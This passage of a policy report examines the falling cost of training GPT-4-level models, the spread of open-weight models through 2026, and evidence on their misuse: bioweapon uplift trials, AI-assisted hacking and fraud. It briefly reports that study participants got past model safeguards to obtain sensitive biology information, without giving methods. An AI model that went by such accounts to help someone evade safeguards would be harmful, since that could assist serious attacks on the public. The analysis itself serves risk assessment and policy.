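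Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in spring 2025, probably reaches GPT-4's level. Scher compared it with the larger Qwen2.5-72B, whose scores had come close to GPT-4's. The newer model did better with about a tenth of the training compute, or roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP. If it counts as GPT-4-level, the compute needed to reach that level fell by at least 4.7x a year, and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs would have kept such models from being trained for barely two years.

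At MIRI's price, that run would have cost about $800,000. Scharre's trend gives about $950,000 for 2025, so his forecast has held up well so far. At the same price, repeating GPT-4's original computation would cost about $20 million, close to what Scharre expected from better hardware alone.

Scher's line for GPT-4's level suggests an even lower cost, about $140,000 by July 2025, but it is less trustworthy. EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, strongly affected the neighbouring line, for scores of 25 or more. The commenter who disputed the method couldn't explain the model's result. A model that small almost certainly lacks GPT-4's breadth of knowledge, whatever its average score.

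A reasonable estimate for the cost of the final training run of a GPT-4-level model in 2026 is a few hundred thousand dollars. That excludes salaries, failed experiments, data collection and the training of any stronger model that supplied examples. A first-time developer would spend several times as much, but still far less than OpenAI spent on GPT-4.

Scharre's prediction about chip-restricted developers is harder to judge. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months, much faster than the two to three years he predicted. But his prediction assumed perfect controls, and the real ones had gaps. Nvidia sold Chinese firms about 100,000 slightly weakened chips before the US government banned those too, and others reportedly smuggled chips or rented them abroad.

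### Lowering the limit every year

Hausenloy and colleagues proposed that regulators lower the threshold as methods improve. Scharre thinks this may be necessary if models at a given level turn out to be dangerous.

He also sees a case for leaving the American reporting threshold of October 2023 at 10²⁶ FLOP. A training run of fixed size gets cheaper only as hardware improves, so the price would fall slowly, from $155 million in 2024 to $30 million in 2029, and few organisations could afford one. Abilities that first appear in a 10²⁸ FLOP model would take about five years to become achievable below the threshold. This is a sensible way to slow down future abilities, but it does nothing about GPT-4-level models, which were below the threshold from the start.

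Keeping GPT-4-level training illegal would require watching smaller and smaller clusters. At full speed, the 16 H100 chips that MIRI would leave unmonitored perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year. If the compute needed for GPT-4's level falls by 3x a year, somebody with 16 unmonitored chips could secretly train such a model within a year by mid-2026. At 6x, that was already possible in spring 2025. (Real runs are slower, so both dates are somewhat early.)

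To keep up from there, a government would have to cut the number of chips it allows at the same rate. At 6x a year, a limit of 16 chips would fall to fewer than three after one year and less than half a chip after two. MIRI concedes that even a cluster of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling compute would probably no longer work.

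The other option is to stop the methods from improving, which is the purpose of MIRI's limits on research. Monitored training runs could use only algorithms that existed before the treaty, probably from an approved list. If this worked perfectly, a fixed threshold would keep matching the same level of capability. But if Ho is right about data, inspectors would also have to police filtering text, writing examples and collecting other models' outputs, most of which looks like ordinary software work. MIRI itself warns that a ban on research would be harder to verify if many people had AI systems that could do the research.

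A limit on compute might by itself slow the research progress that lowers this cost. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the most important improvements only show their value in large training runs, researchers who can't do large runs will neither discover them nor benefit from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* agrees that progress could stall if compute stopped growing, but suggests that researchers might respond by getting better at small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. That would be the worst kind of progress for containing GPT-4-level models, because it would help the people whom inspectors find hardest to watch.

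### What "impractical for long" means in years

Kapoor and Narayanan were about right that licensing would gain a few years at most, if the rule is based on a fixed amount of compute. Even if the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level had only halved each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have kept GPT-4-level training illegal for 4.3 years.

A stricter limit lasts longer. Each factor of ten between the compute used in the original training run and the limit adds 2.1 years if the compute needed falls 3x a year, 1.3 years at 6x and 10 months at 16x. A limit of 10²³ FLOP set in March 2023 would therefore have held until about the start of 2028 at 3x, or until early 2026 at 6x, but it would also have covered far more harmless models.

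The falling cost of training is strong evidence that a fixed limit won't work as a permanent barrier, and it makes a limit that is repeatedly lowered very intrusive within a few years. It doesn't rule out that a delay of two or three years would be worthwhile, or that a government willing to control chips and research as tightly as MIRI proposes could gain more time. Falling costs also don't account for most people's access to GPT-4-level models, which came from companies that had spent much more than a few hundred thousand dollars on training and published their models for free.

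## How GPT-4-level models spread between 2023 and 2026

By the summer of 2024, roughly 14 to 16 months after GPT-4's release, anyone could download a model about as capable. No American law restricted publishing such models during that time, so the delay reflects how long other developers took to build one and decide to give it away.

The exact date depends on how people compare the models. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.0, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch recalculates the scores as it adds results, so a model's score can change by a few points.

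The table uses the May 2026 edition. The last column shows how much memory the weights take up at one byte per parameter, a common form of compression.

| Model | Developer | Weights public | Months after GPT-4 | ECI | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | Meta (US) | Leaked by March 2023 | 0 | 109.3 | 65 GB |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta (US) | July 2023 | 4 | 113.1 | 70 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta (US) | April 2024 | 13 | 122.7 | 70 GB |
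| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek (China) | May 2024 | 14 | 124.4 | 236 GB |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba (China) | June 2024 | 15 | 125.7 | 72 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 16 | 129.1 | 405 GB |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral (France) | July 2024 | 16 | 127.6 | 123 GB |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft (US) | December 2024 | 21 | 131.2 | 14 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | December 2024 | 21 | 133.1 | 671 GB |

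### Which model got there first

The early open models were much weaker than GPT-4. LLaMA-65B, the largest of the leaked models, trailed it by about 17 points, roughly twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Llama 2 was only a little better than LLaMA-65B. In Epoch AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, Llama 2 scored 25%, the same as random guessing, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%.

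The gap between open models and the original GPT-4 closed in 2024. Some time after November 2023, a speaker on ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, had said that no open model came close to the original GPT-4 and that the gap was widening. The claim that none came close was fair at the time. Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral published in December 2023, scores 117.7, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

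Three open-weight models could each be considered the first to match GPT-4. In April 2024, Llama 3 70B overtook the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scores only 121.8. In May, DeepSeek-V2 came within two points of the stronger March 2023 version. Epoch AI counts this as catching up, because the difference is not statistically significant, and DeepSeek-V2 also scored 42% on GPQA Diamond. In July, Llama 3.1 405B became the first to score clearly higher than the March version.

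Other tests also suggest that open models caught up with GPT-4 in mid-2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that it took more than a year for an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems. Fortune (2024) reported that the same model equalled or narrowly beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's newer model, on some benchmarks.

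DeepSeek-V3 arrived five months later and was already well ahead of GPT-4, though it sometimes gets the credit. It scored close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best closed models of late 2024. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, RedMonk (2026) reports about 96% for both models, compared with 92% for GPT-4.

The main uncertainty is GPT-4's score, which could be from 121.5 to 134.0. If it is at the bottom of that range, Llama 3 70B matched it after 13 months. If it is at the top, no open model clearly matched it until DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025, 22 months after GPT-4. GPT-4 could also take images as input, which none of the early models that matched its score could do. Llama 3.2 90B, an open model that accepts images, reached 125.7 in September 2024.

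### Running one at home

A model that anyone can download still needs a machine with enough memory to hold it. Developers usually publish weights at two bytes per parameter. Users can compress them to one byte or half a byte, with some loss of accuracy.

Stored at one byte per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B fills most of the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight H100 chips. That put it within reach of companies and universities but not hobbyists. DeepSeek-V2 uses only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each word fragment, so it needs much less computation to run, but the whole model still has to be in memory.

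Qwen2.5-32B, released by Alibaba in September 2024, was probably the first GPT-4-level model to fit on one gaming card. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes about 16 GB of memory, and high-end cards have 24 GB. Epoch's October 2025 edition gives it a score of 128.5, against 125.6 for GPT-4. Phi-4 followed in December 2024 and needs even less memory. Someone with two cards, or an expensive desktop with a lot of shared memory, could already have run a compressed Qwen2-72B in June 2024.

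GPT-4-level performance took about 18 months to reach a single consumer machine. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. The two figures are easier to reconcile if the target is the weaker June 2023 version of GPT-4. Google's Gemma 2 27B, which also fits on one card, passed that version's score almost exactly a year later.

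Even small models have caught up with GPT-4 on some tests. RedMonk found that a model with 7 billion parameters scored about 15% on GSM8K in July 2023, and that one with 8 billion scored 93% in May 2026. The newer model scored slightly higher than GPT-4 and would fit on an ordinary laptop. But GSM8K tests only school mathematics, which is a small part of what people used GPT-4 for.

### Kimi K3 and the leaders of 2026

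By 2026 the strongest open models were far more capable than GPT-4. In Epoch's May edition, Kimi K2.6 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI scores 151.6, slightly above GPT-5. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open-weight model at the time, and it reportedly matched and sometimes outperformed the most advanced American systems.

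Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the excitement about it, but that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. They probably overstate the first point, but a model can match another on benchmarks long before people find it as useful.

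Few people can run Kimi K3 on their own hardware, because its weights alone fill 35 H100s at one byte per parameter, or 18 at half a byte. But as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out, any company with servers can host an open model and sell access, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. A user whom one host turns away can go to another or rent the hardware, so no single company controls who can use Kimi K3.

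### Leaks, releases and independent training

Every GPT-4-level model in the table became available because its developer chose to publish it. The only model in the table that leaked was LLaMA, which was far less capable than GPT-4. GPT-4's weights have never become public.

Chinese companies had commercial and political reasons to publish their models. GZERO Media explains that American export controls leave them with fewer advanced chips, and that publishing a model gets them free help from developers around the world, who improve it and make it run on cheaper hardware. Other countries also come to depend on Chinese technology, which may increase Beijing's influence.

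Between 7 May and 24 July 2024, four developers in three countries published models they had trained themselves that scored within two points of GPT-4 or above it. One of them, DeepSeek-V2, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. Another, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice as much as GPT-4. A regulator who watched only the largest training runs would have noticed Meta's model but could easily have missed DeepSeek's.

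To delay the general availability of GPT-4-level models beyond the summer of 2024, governments would have had to stop all four companies, and others were close behind.

### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

A developer can also learn from a stronger model without having its weights. In distillation, the developer sends the stronger model (the teacher) many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. The answers give the student worked examples of skills that the teacher's developer had to figure out how to train. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The practice is disputed when a company uses a paid service to distill a competitor's model without permission.

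In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how much distillation can achieve by further training one of Meta's open 70-billion-parameter models on the outputs of R1. In Epoch's October 2025 edition, the resulting model scores 136.4, compared with 127.5 for Meta's own best model of that size and 138.0 for R1. The extra training therefore closed about 85% of the gap between Meta's model and R1. This was close to a best case, since DeepSeek owned R1 and could use all of its written reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide much of their models' reasoning from customers, partly to make distillation harder.

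In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that Chinese AI companies had distilled its Claude models. The Manhattan Institute says that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to distill American models and then published the results as open weights. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, but he offered no public proof. In September, the National Security Agency and other American agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms.

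Moonshot denied the accusation about Kimi K3, saying that the 37 days between the releases of Fable 5 and Kimi K3 were too few to train a leading model. GZERO Media reported that several researchers also questioned whether the accusation was technically plausible.

The timing is a strong argument against the idea that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable 5's outputs. It is a weaker argument against the idea that Moonshot fine-tuned a nearly finished model on them, which a company could do within weeks. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models, although none of this shows that it did either.

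Nobody has established how much of the catch-up comes from distillation. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's view, argues that distillation doesn't explain all of China's lead in open models, because Chinese companies also have excellent researchers, substantial compute and strong models of their own. The piece describes distillation as a way to shorten the expensive last stretch between a strong model and the frontier. The experiment with R1 fits this, because Meta's model was already good before DeepSeek improved it.

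Chinese developers seem to make up for their shortage of chips in other ways. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with perhaps a tenth of the training compute (Epoch's figure for GPT-5 is speculative). Distillation, better methods, or knowing from the start which goals are achievable could explain this.

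American companies have hidden their models' reasoning, and Anthropic has blocked customers in China, but the gap has not grown much. Either these barriers don't stop distillation or distillation matters less than the companies say.

This uncertainty matters less for GPT-4-level models. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 from the start, so other developers could train their own models on its outputs whether or not anyone published the weights of a similar model.

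### Three months, four months or a year

The open-weight lag is the time between the first model to reach a given capability and the first open-weight model to match it. The lag was 14 to 16 months for GPT-4's level, but Epoch AI's best-known estimates of the lag are much shorter.

Epoch found that open-weight models lagged the best models overall by an average of 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each score, it measured the time between the first model of any kind to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the remaining difference wasn't statistically significant.

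That average includes the long gap before open models matched GPT-4, but they caught up with later closed models much faster. Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, about a month after Claude's release. DeepSeek-R1 surpassed OpenAI's o1-preview four months after o1-preview was released.

Epoch's newer estimate of the lag is four months, averaged over January to late May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than the day's best open model. It counted the leading model as not significantly better if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of simulations that allowed for noise in the scores. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher would have given a lag of six months. Because the two averages use different methods, the rise from three months to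 four is weak evidence that the gap has grown.

In November 2024, Epoch estimated that open models lagged about a year behind closed ones, Time reported. Most of the evidence at the time came from how slowly open models had caught up with GPT-4; Llama 3.1 405B took 16 months. R1 and the Chinese models that followed it had not yet been released.

MIT researcher Shayne Longpre, citing Epoch, puts the lag at three to six months. He told Fast Company Middle East that it has shrunk because much of the progress now comes after a model ships, when companies fine-tune it, use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or give it more time to work on each answer. These steps need less compute than building a new model, so a developer with fewer chips can keep up more easily.

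*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different index and finds that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 within 3.4 months of GPT-5.4's release. Anthropic's Fable 5 was already well ahead of both.

The true lag is probably longer than these averages. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. In one comparison, the gap was almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicated, although poor hosting of the open models may have exaggerated the difference. Open models were about seven months behind in September 2026 on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, and the lag was similar on hacking tasks.

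Companies also have their best models for some time before anyone else does. According to the speaker on ChinaTalk, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Models at GPT-4's level became downloadable 21 to 23 months after that training finished. Someone at OpenAI could therefore have warned defenders well before the public release.

The short average lags are a guide to how soon open models will match today's best closed ones. But a government that assumed a three-month lag in March 2023 would have wrongly expected an open equivalent of GPT-4 by June.

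### If the United States had banned release in 2023

Suppose that in 2023 the United States had forbidden American developers to publish the weights of any model that matched GPT-4, while letting them sell access to it. The ban would have blocked the open release of Llama 3.1 405B, Phi-4, Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. It wouldn't have covered LLaMA or Llama 2, which were well below GPT-4's level. It also wouldn't have applied to DeepSeek or Alibaba in China, or Mistral in France.

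Epoch's scores give a rough idea of how much time this would have gained. The answer depends on what counts as a match.

| Standard for matching GPT-4 | First open-weight model | First from outside the United States | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not significantly worse | DeepSeek-V2, 7 May 2024 | The same model | None |
| Higher score | Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 | Mistral Large 2, 24 July 2024 | 1 day |
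| Higher even at the low end of its uncertainty range | Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 26 December 2024 | 5 months |

Mistral's licence forbids commercial use, but that would not stop a criminal. If France had joined the ban, the next model to score higher than GPT-4 would have been Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, a delay of two months. The ban would not have delayed models that can run on one consumer machine, because Qwen2.5-32B was also Chinese.

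These figures assume that foreign developers would have released the same models on the same dates. They might have been slower without American work to build on. DeepSeek, for example, built a distilled version of R1 from a Meta model that was itself above the GPT-4 line. But the ban would have had an effect only once American developers had GPT-4-level weights to publish, in the spring or summer of 2024. By then DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2-72B were finished or nearly so, and their developers could still have legally used what they had learned from LLaMA and Llama 2. Losing access to American open models would therefore have affected the second wave of foreign models much more than the first.

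A policy much broader than a ban on releasing weights could have delayed foreign developers longer. If the United States had also kept Chinese companies from using GPT-4 through OpenAI's service, and American researchers had stopped publishing their methods, foreign developers would have had less to learn from. Nobody knows how many months this would have added, and the limit on access would have been difficult to enforce against customers who hid their identity.

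There are also reasons to expect a smaller gain. Meta might have shared its model with selected researchers, as it did with LLaMA, and one of them might have leaked it. Developers could have published models just below the limit for others to fine-tune. Llama 3.1 70B, released the same day as the 405B version, scores 125.5, half a point less than GPT-4. A rule based on compute would have missed more models. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's training compute, would have covered Llama 3.1 405B but not the 70B version, which took 7.9 × 10²⁴, or Phi-4, which took less than 10²⁴.

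Foreign companies might even have had more reason to publish. If American companies can't supply the free models developers want, a Chinese company that does gains more users and influence.

The gain is most likely between zero and five months. It would be a year only if foreign developers had relied on American help far more than the dates of their first GPT-4-level models suggest.

The ban would have had a much larger effect on who supplied the models. Even though American companies were free to publish their models, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. Users have built more than 151,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family, 2.6 times as many as on all of Meta's models. Some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are based on Chinese models.

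The United States now has even less control over the most capable open-weight models. The highest-scoring ones in Epoch's table for the first five months of 2026 all came from Chinese companies. An American ban on publishing weights would have left them all online, which is why the debate in Washington after Kimi K3 turned to restricting Americans' access to Chinese models.

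## What harm GPT-4-level models have made possible

More than two years have passed since GPT-4-level models became available for anyone to download in the summer of 2024, and no catastrophe has followed. A list of crimes involving AI wouldn't show how much of the damage the models caused, because people already committed fraud, broke into computers and spread propaganda before GPT-4 existed.

### Marginal risk

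Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it. Their 25 contributors include Narayanan and employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. Applied to phishing, where a criminal sends an email to trick somebody into revealing a password, the steps are:

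1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. A lone fraudster and a foreign intelligence service will use a model differently.
2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals already write phishing emails themselves.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as email filters.
4. Look for evidence that the model lets criminals do more damage despite those defences.
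5. Consider how easily people could improve the defences, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to check seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The studies of phishing and disinformation, for example, neither described existing defences nor gave evidence of marginal risk. The danger might be real, but those studies hadn't demonstrated it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools and closed models.

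The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose phishing would cost a country $100 million a year without language models, $110 million if people could use them only through companies' services, and $112 million if people could also download them. (These figures are invented.) A ban on training such models could then prevent $12 million of damage a year, while a rule that let OpenAI sell access to GPT-4 and forbade only the release of weights could prevent just $2 million.

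### Early tests in biology

The most feared misuse was a biological attack. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) recounts that when OpenAI assessed GPT-4 in 2023, it said a "key risk driver" was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information and explain it in terms a non-expert could understand. This would save an attacker time. In January 2024, two organisations published experiments on how much difference such help made.

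In a study for the RAND Corporation, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three play terrorists or mercenaries and plan an attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

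Attack plans from teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, and plans from teams without one scored 3.52. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough for an effective attack. Who was on the team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams that knew little about biology or language models used a model and still produced two of the three worst plans. The best plan came from a team skilled at getting around safeguards, although that plan was reviewed less thoroughly than the others. The team got its biological information mostly from published papers.

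OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. All participants answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, but OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects.

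OpenAI's biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students had a version with ordinary safeguards. The biologists might therefore have gained more either because they knew what to ask or because the model didn't refuse. The RAND experiment has a similar problem, since one of its models refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. People can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights have been released, and the biologists' result is the better guide to a model without them.

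Walsh (2024) cautioned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that both organisations may have overstated their conclusions. RAND, for example, had tested only whether a model helped people write a plan. Hooker and co-authors, some of them at the AI developer Cohere, later reviewed the research and found it young and often speculative. The available studies, they found, suggested no immediate risk from the models of the time.

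### 153 novices in a laboratory

Neither experiment tested whether people could do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this between June and August 2025 with 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without any language model.

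Over eight weeks, each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a stand-in virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and made them choose materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The models ran without the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, which makes the trial more relevant to open models than the RAND experiment was.

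The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether someone completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
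| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Almost everybody failed with or without the models, although forecasters had expected the models to more than double the completion rate. The models gave useful step-by-step advice on growing cells, and people who had them succeeded about six days earlier. The models were much worse at helping people assemble DNA, often recommending the wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

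The models still seem to have helped people make progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. They also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that access to models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this calculation after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

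The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

### What the trial implies about GPT-4

The participants used models much stronger than GPT-4. These included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks of the study, GPT-5, which scores 24 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. If these models helped novices only modestly, GPT-4 would probably have helped them less. This assumes only that a weaker model isn't more useful to a beginner than a stronger one.

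The trial can't show that the help was negligible, because so few people completed the central tasks. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If the odds had tripled, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would still have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

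The paid volunteers' situation also differed from a terrorist's. They could work on the tasks only during sessions over eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker could take years. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, possibly with a model's advice. They also split the process into separate, simplified tasks that participants never had to combine.

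Models of the same generation helped novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 people who answered difficult biology questions or solved problems by programming. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet had also answered four of the question sets, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

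The models often scored even higher alone than when novices used them. That helps explain why the two studies found such different effects. A novice who gets the right answer from a model has finished a multiple-choice question, but in a laboratory they still have to keep the cells alive.

Almost 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards. If the safeguards on companies' services were this weak in mid-2025, publishing the weights of an equally capable model would have added less risk than people who trusted those safeguards assumed. Publishing weights would add more risk if the safeguards improved.

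### A dispute over practical skill

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, disagree that this evidence is reassuring. They asked three 2024 models for help making a live virus from commercially available synthetic DNA, and report that all three gave accurate guidance. One was Llama 3.1 405B, the first open-weight model to score clearly above GPT-4. They conclude that these models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

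Many experts doubt this because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by watching and doing. Brent and McKelvey think safety assessments rely too heavily on that barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb, which he used in 2011, long before a language model could have helped him. The case is a good reason not to assume that amateurs will fail, but it is little evidence of how much a model adds.

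Accurate instructions also don't show how much a novice gains from them. In the laboratory trial, people with access to stronger models than Llama 3.1 405B still usually failed at the harder tasks, so Brent and McKelvey's conclusion looks too strong for the average beginner. A persistent person with some training might still use such a model to solve a problem that would otherwise have stopped them, and a trial of 153 novices is poorly suited to finding such a person.

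The best estimate is therefore that GPT-4-level models increase the risk of a biological attack, but by too little for these experiments to measure. Whether that increase is tolerable depends on how much damage an attack could do. A 1.4-fold improvement would matter a great deal if the outcome could be a pandemic, but hardly at all if the worst outcome were a ruined experiment.

### Hacking

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in one part of hacking, the automated search for software flaws, because attackers and defenders had long had free tools for it. Language models could also help defenders, and researchers had already used one to extend OSS-Fuzz, a tool that tests widely used software by feeding it unusual inputs.

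Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully automated the search for software flaws with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools that supposedly did so, but it was unclear whether these used open models. A closed service wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker, because an attacker's request looks much like a defender's. The low estimate assumes that defenders keep getting the best tools and use them, and it doesn't cover other kinds of hacking, such as writing malicious software.

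In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LameHug, which it linked with moderate confidence to a Russian state hacking group. After infecting a computer, LameHug used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write commands for collecting information and documents. That model is a programming version of the GPT-4-level Qwen2.5-32B.

In the LameHug malware, a capable attacker used an open model at about GPT-4's level in a real operation. The model probably added little risk, because a programmer could have written the commands it generated in advance. The attackers also reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, which could have cut them off, instead of running a private copy, which is the main advantage of open weights.

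The most serious cases companies disclosed that year involved closed models much stronger than GPT-4. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming assistant, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November, it said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic said the model had done most of the work itself.

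Anthropic found these attacks because it could watch how customers used its service, and it then banned the accounts. Nobody can watch a model running on an attacker's own computer in the same way, which is Pan and Cheng's main reason for thinking that models people can run locally make misuse harder to detect. The published cases therefore almost certainly understate the misuse of open models, and they don't show that criminals prefer closed ones. Closed access didn't prevent these attacks, but it let Anthropic stop them once it noticed.

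### Fraud, propaganda and fake images

Fraud and propaganda are more plausible uses for a GPT-4-level model than bioweapons because the model is best at writing. It can write fluent messages in many languages and tailor each one to its target. But a fraudster still has to get past email filters and persuade somebody to pay, and a propagandist still needs accounts and an audience. A large number of AI-written messages would show that the models were being used this way, but not that people had lost more money or changed their minds as a result.

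Publishing the weights should add even less risk. A company that runs a closed service can rarely recognise a single request for a fraudulent email, but it has a better chance of noticing an account that requests 50,000. Someone who downloads the model avoids this monitoring, so the weights are most useful to criminals who work on a scale that would attract attention.

The clearest harm that Kapoor and colleagues found came from a different kind of open model, image generators, which people had used to make vast numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent. Image-editing software and earlier AI tools could already do this, and one automated account on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such pictures. But open models let people train a generator on photographs of a particular person, and anyone with a copy could then use it without special skill.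 Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable and the available defences weak.

Keeping GPT-4-level models from spreading would have done almost nothing to reduce the harm from AI-generated sexual images. The image generators needed far less computation to train than GPT-4 did, and many could run on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally too late to keep the underlying generators from spreading, but they supported action against versions made for sexual images and against websites that distribute those images. Training compute and exam scores were poor predictors of which open models would hurt people.

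### How much an old model can improve

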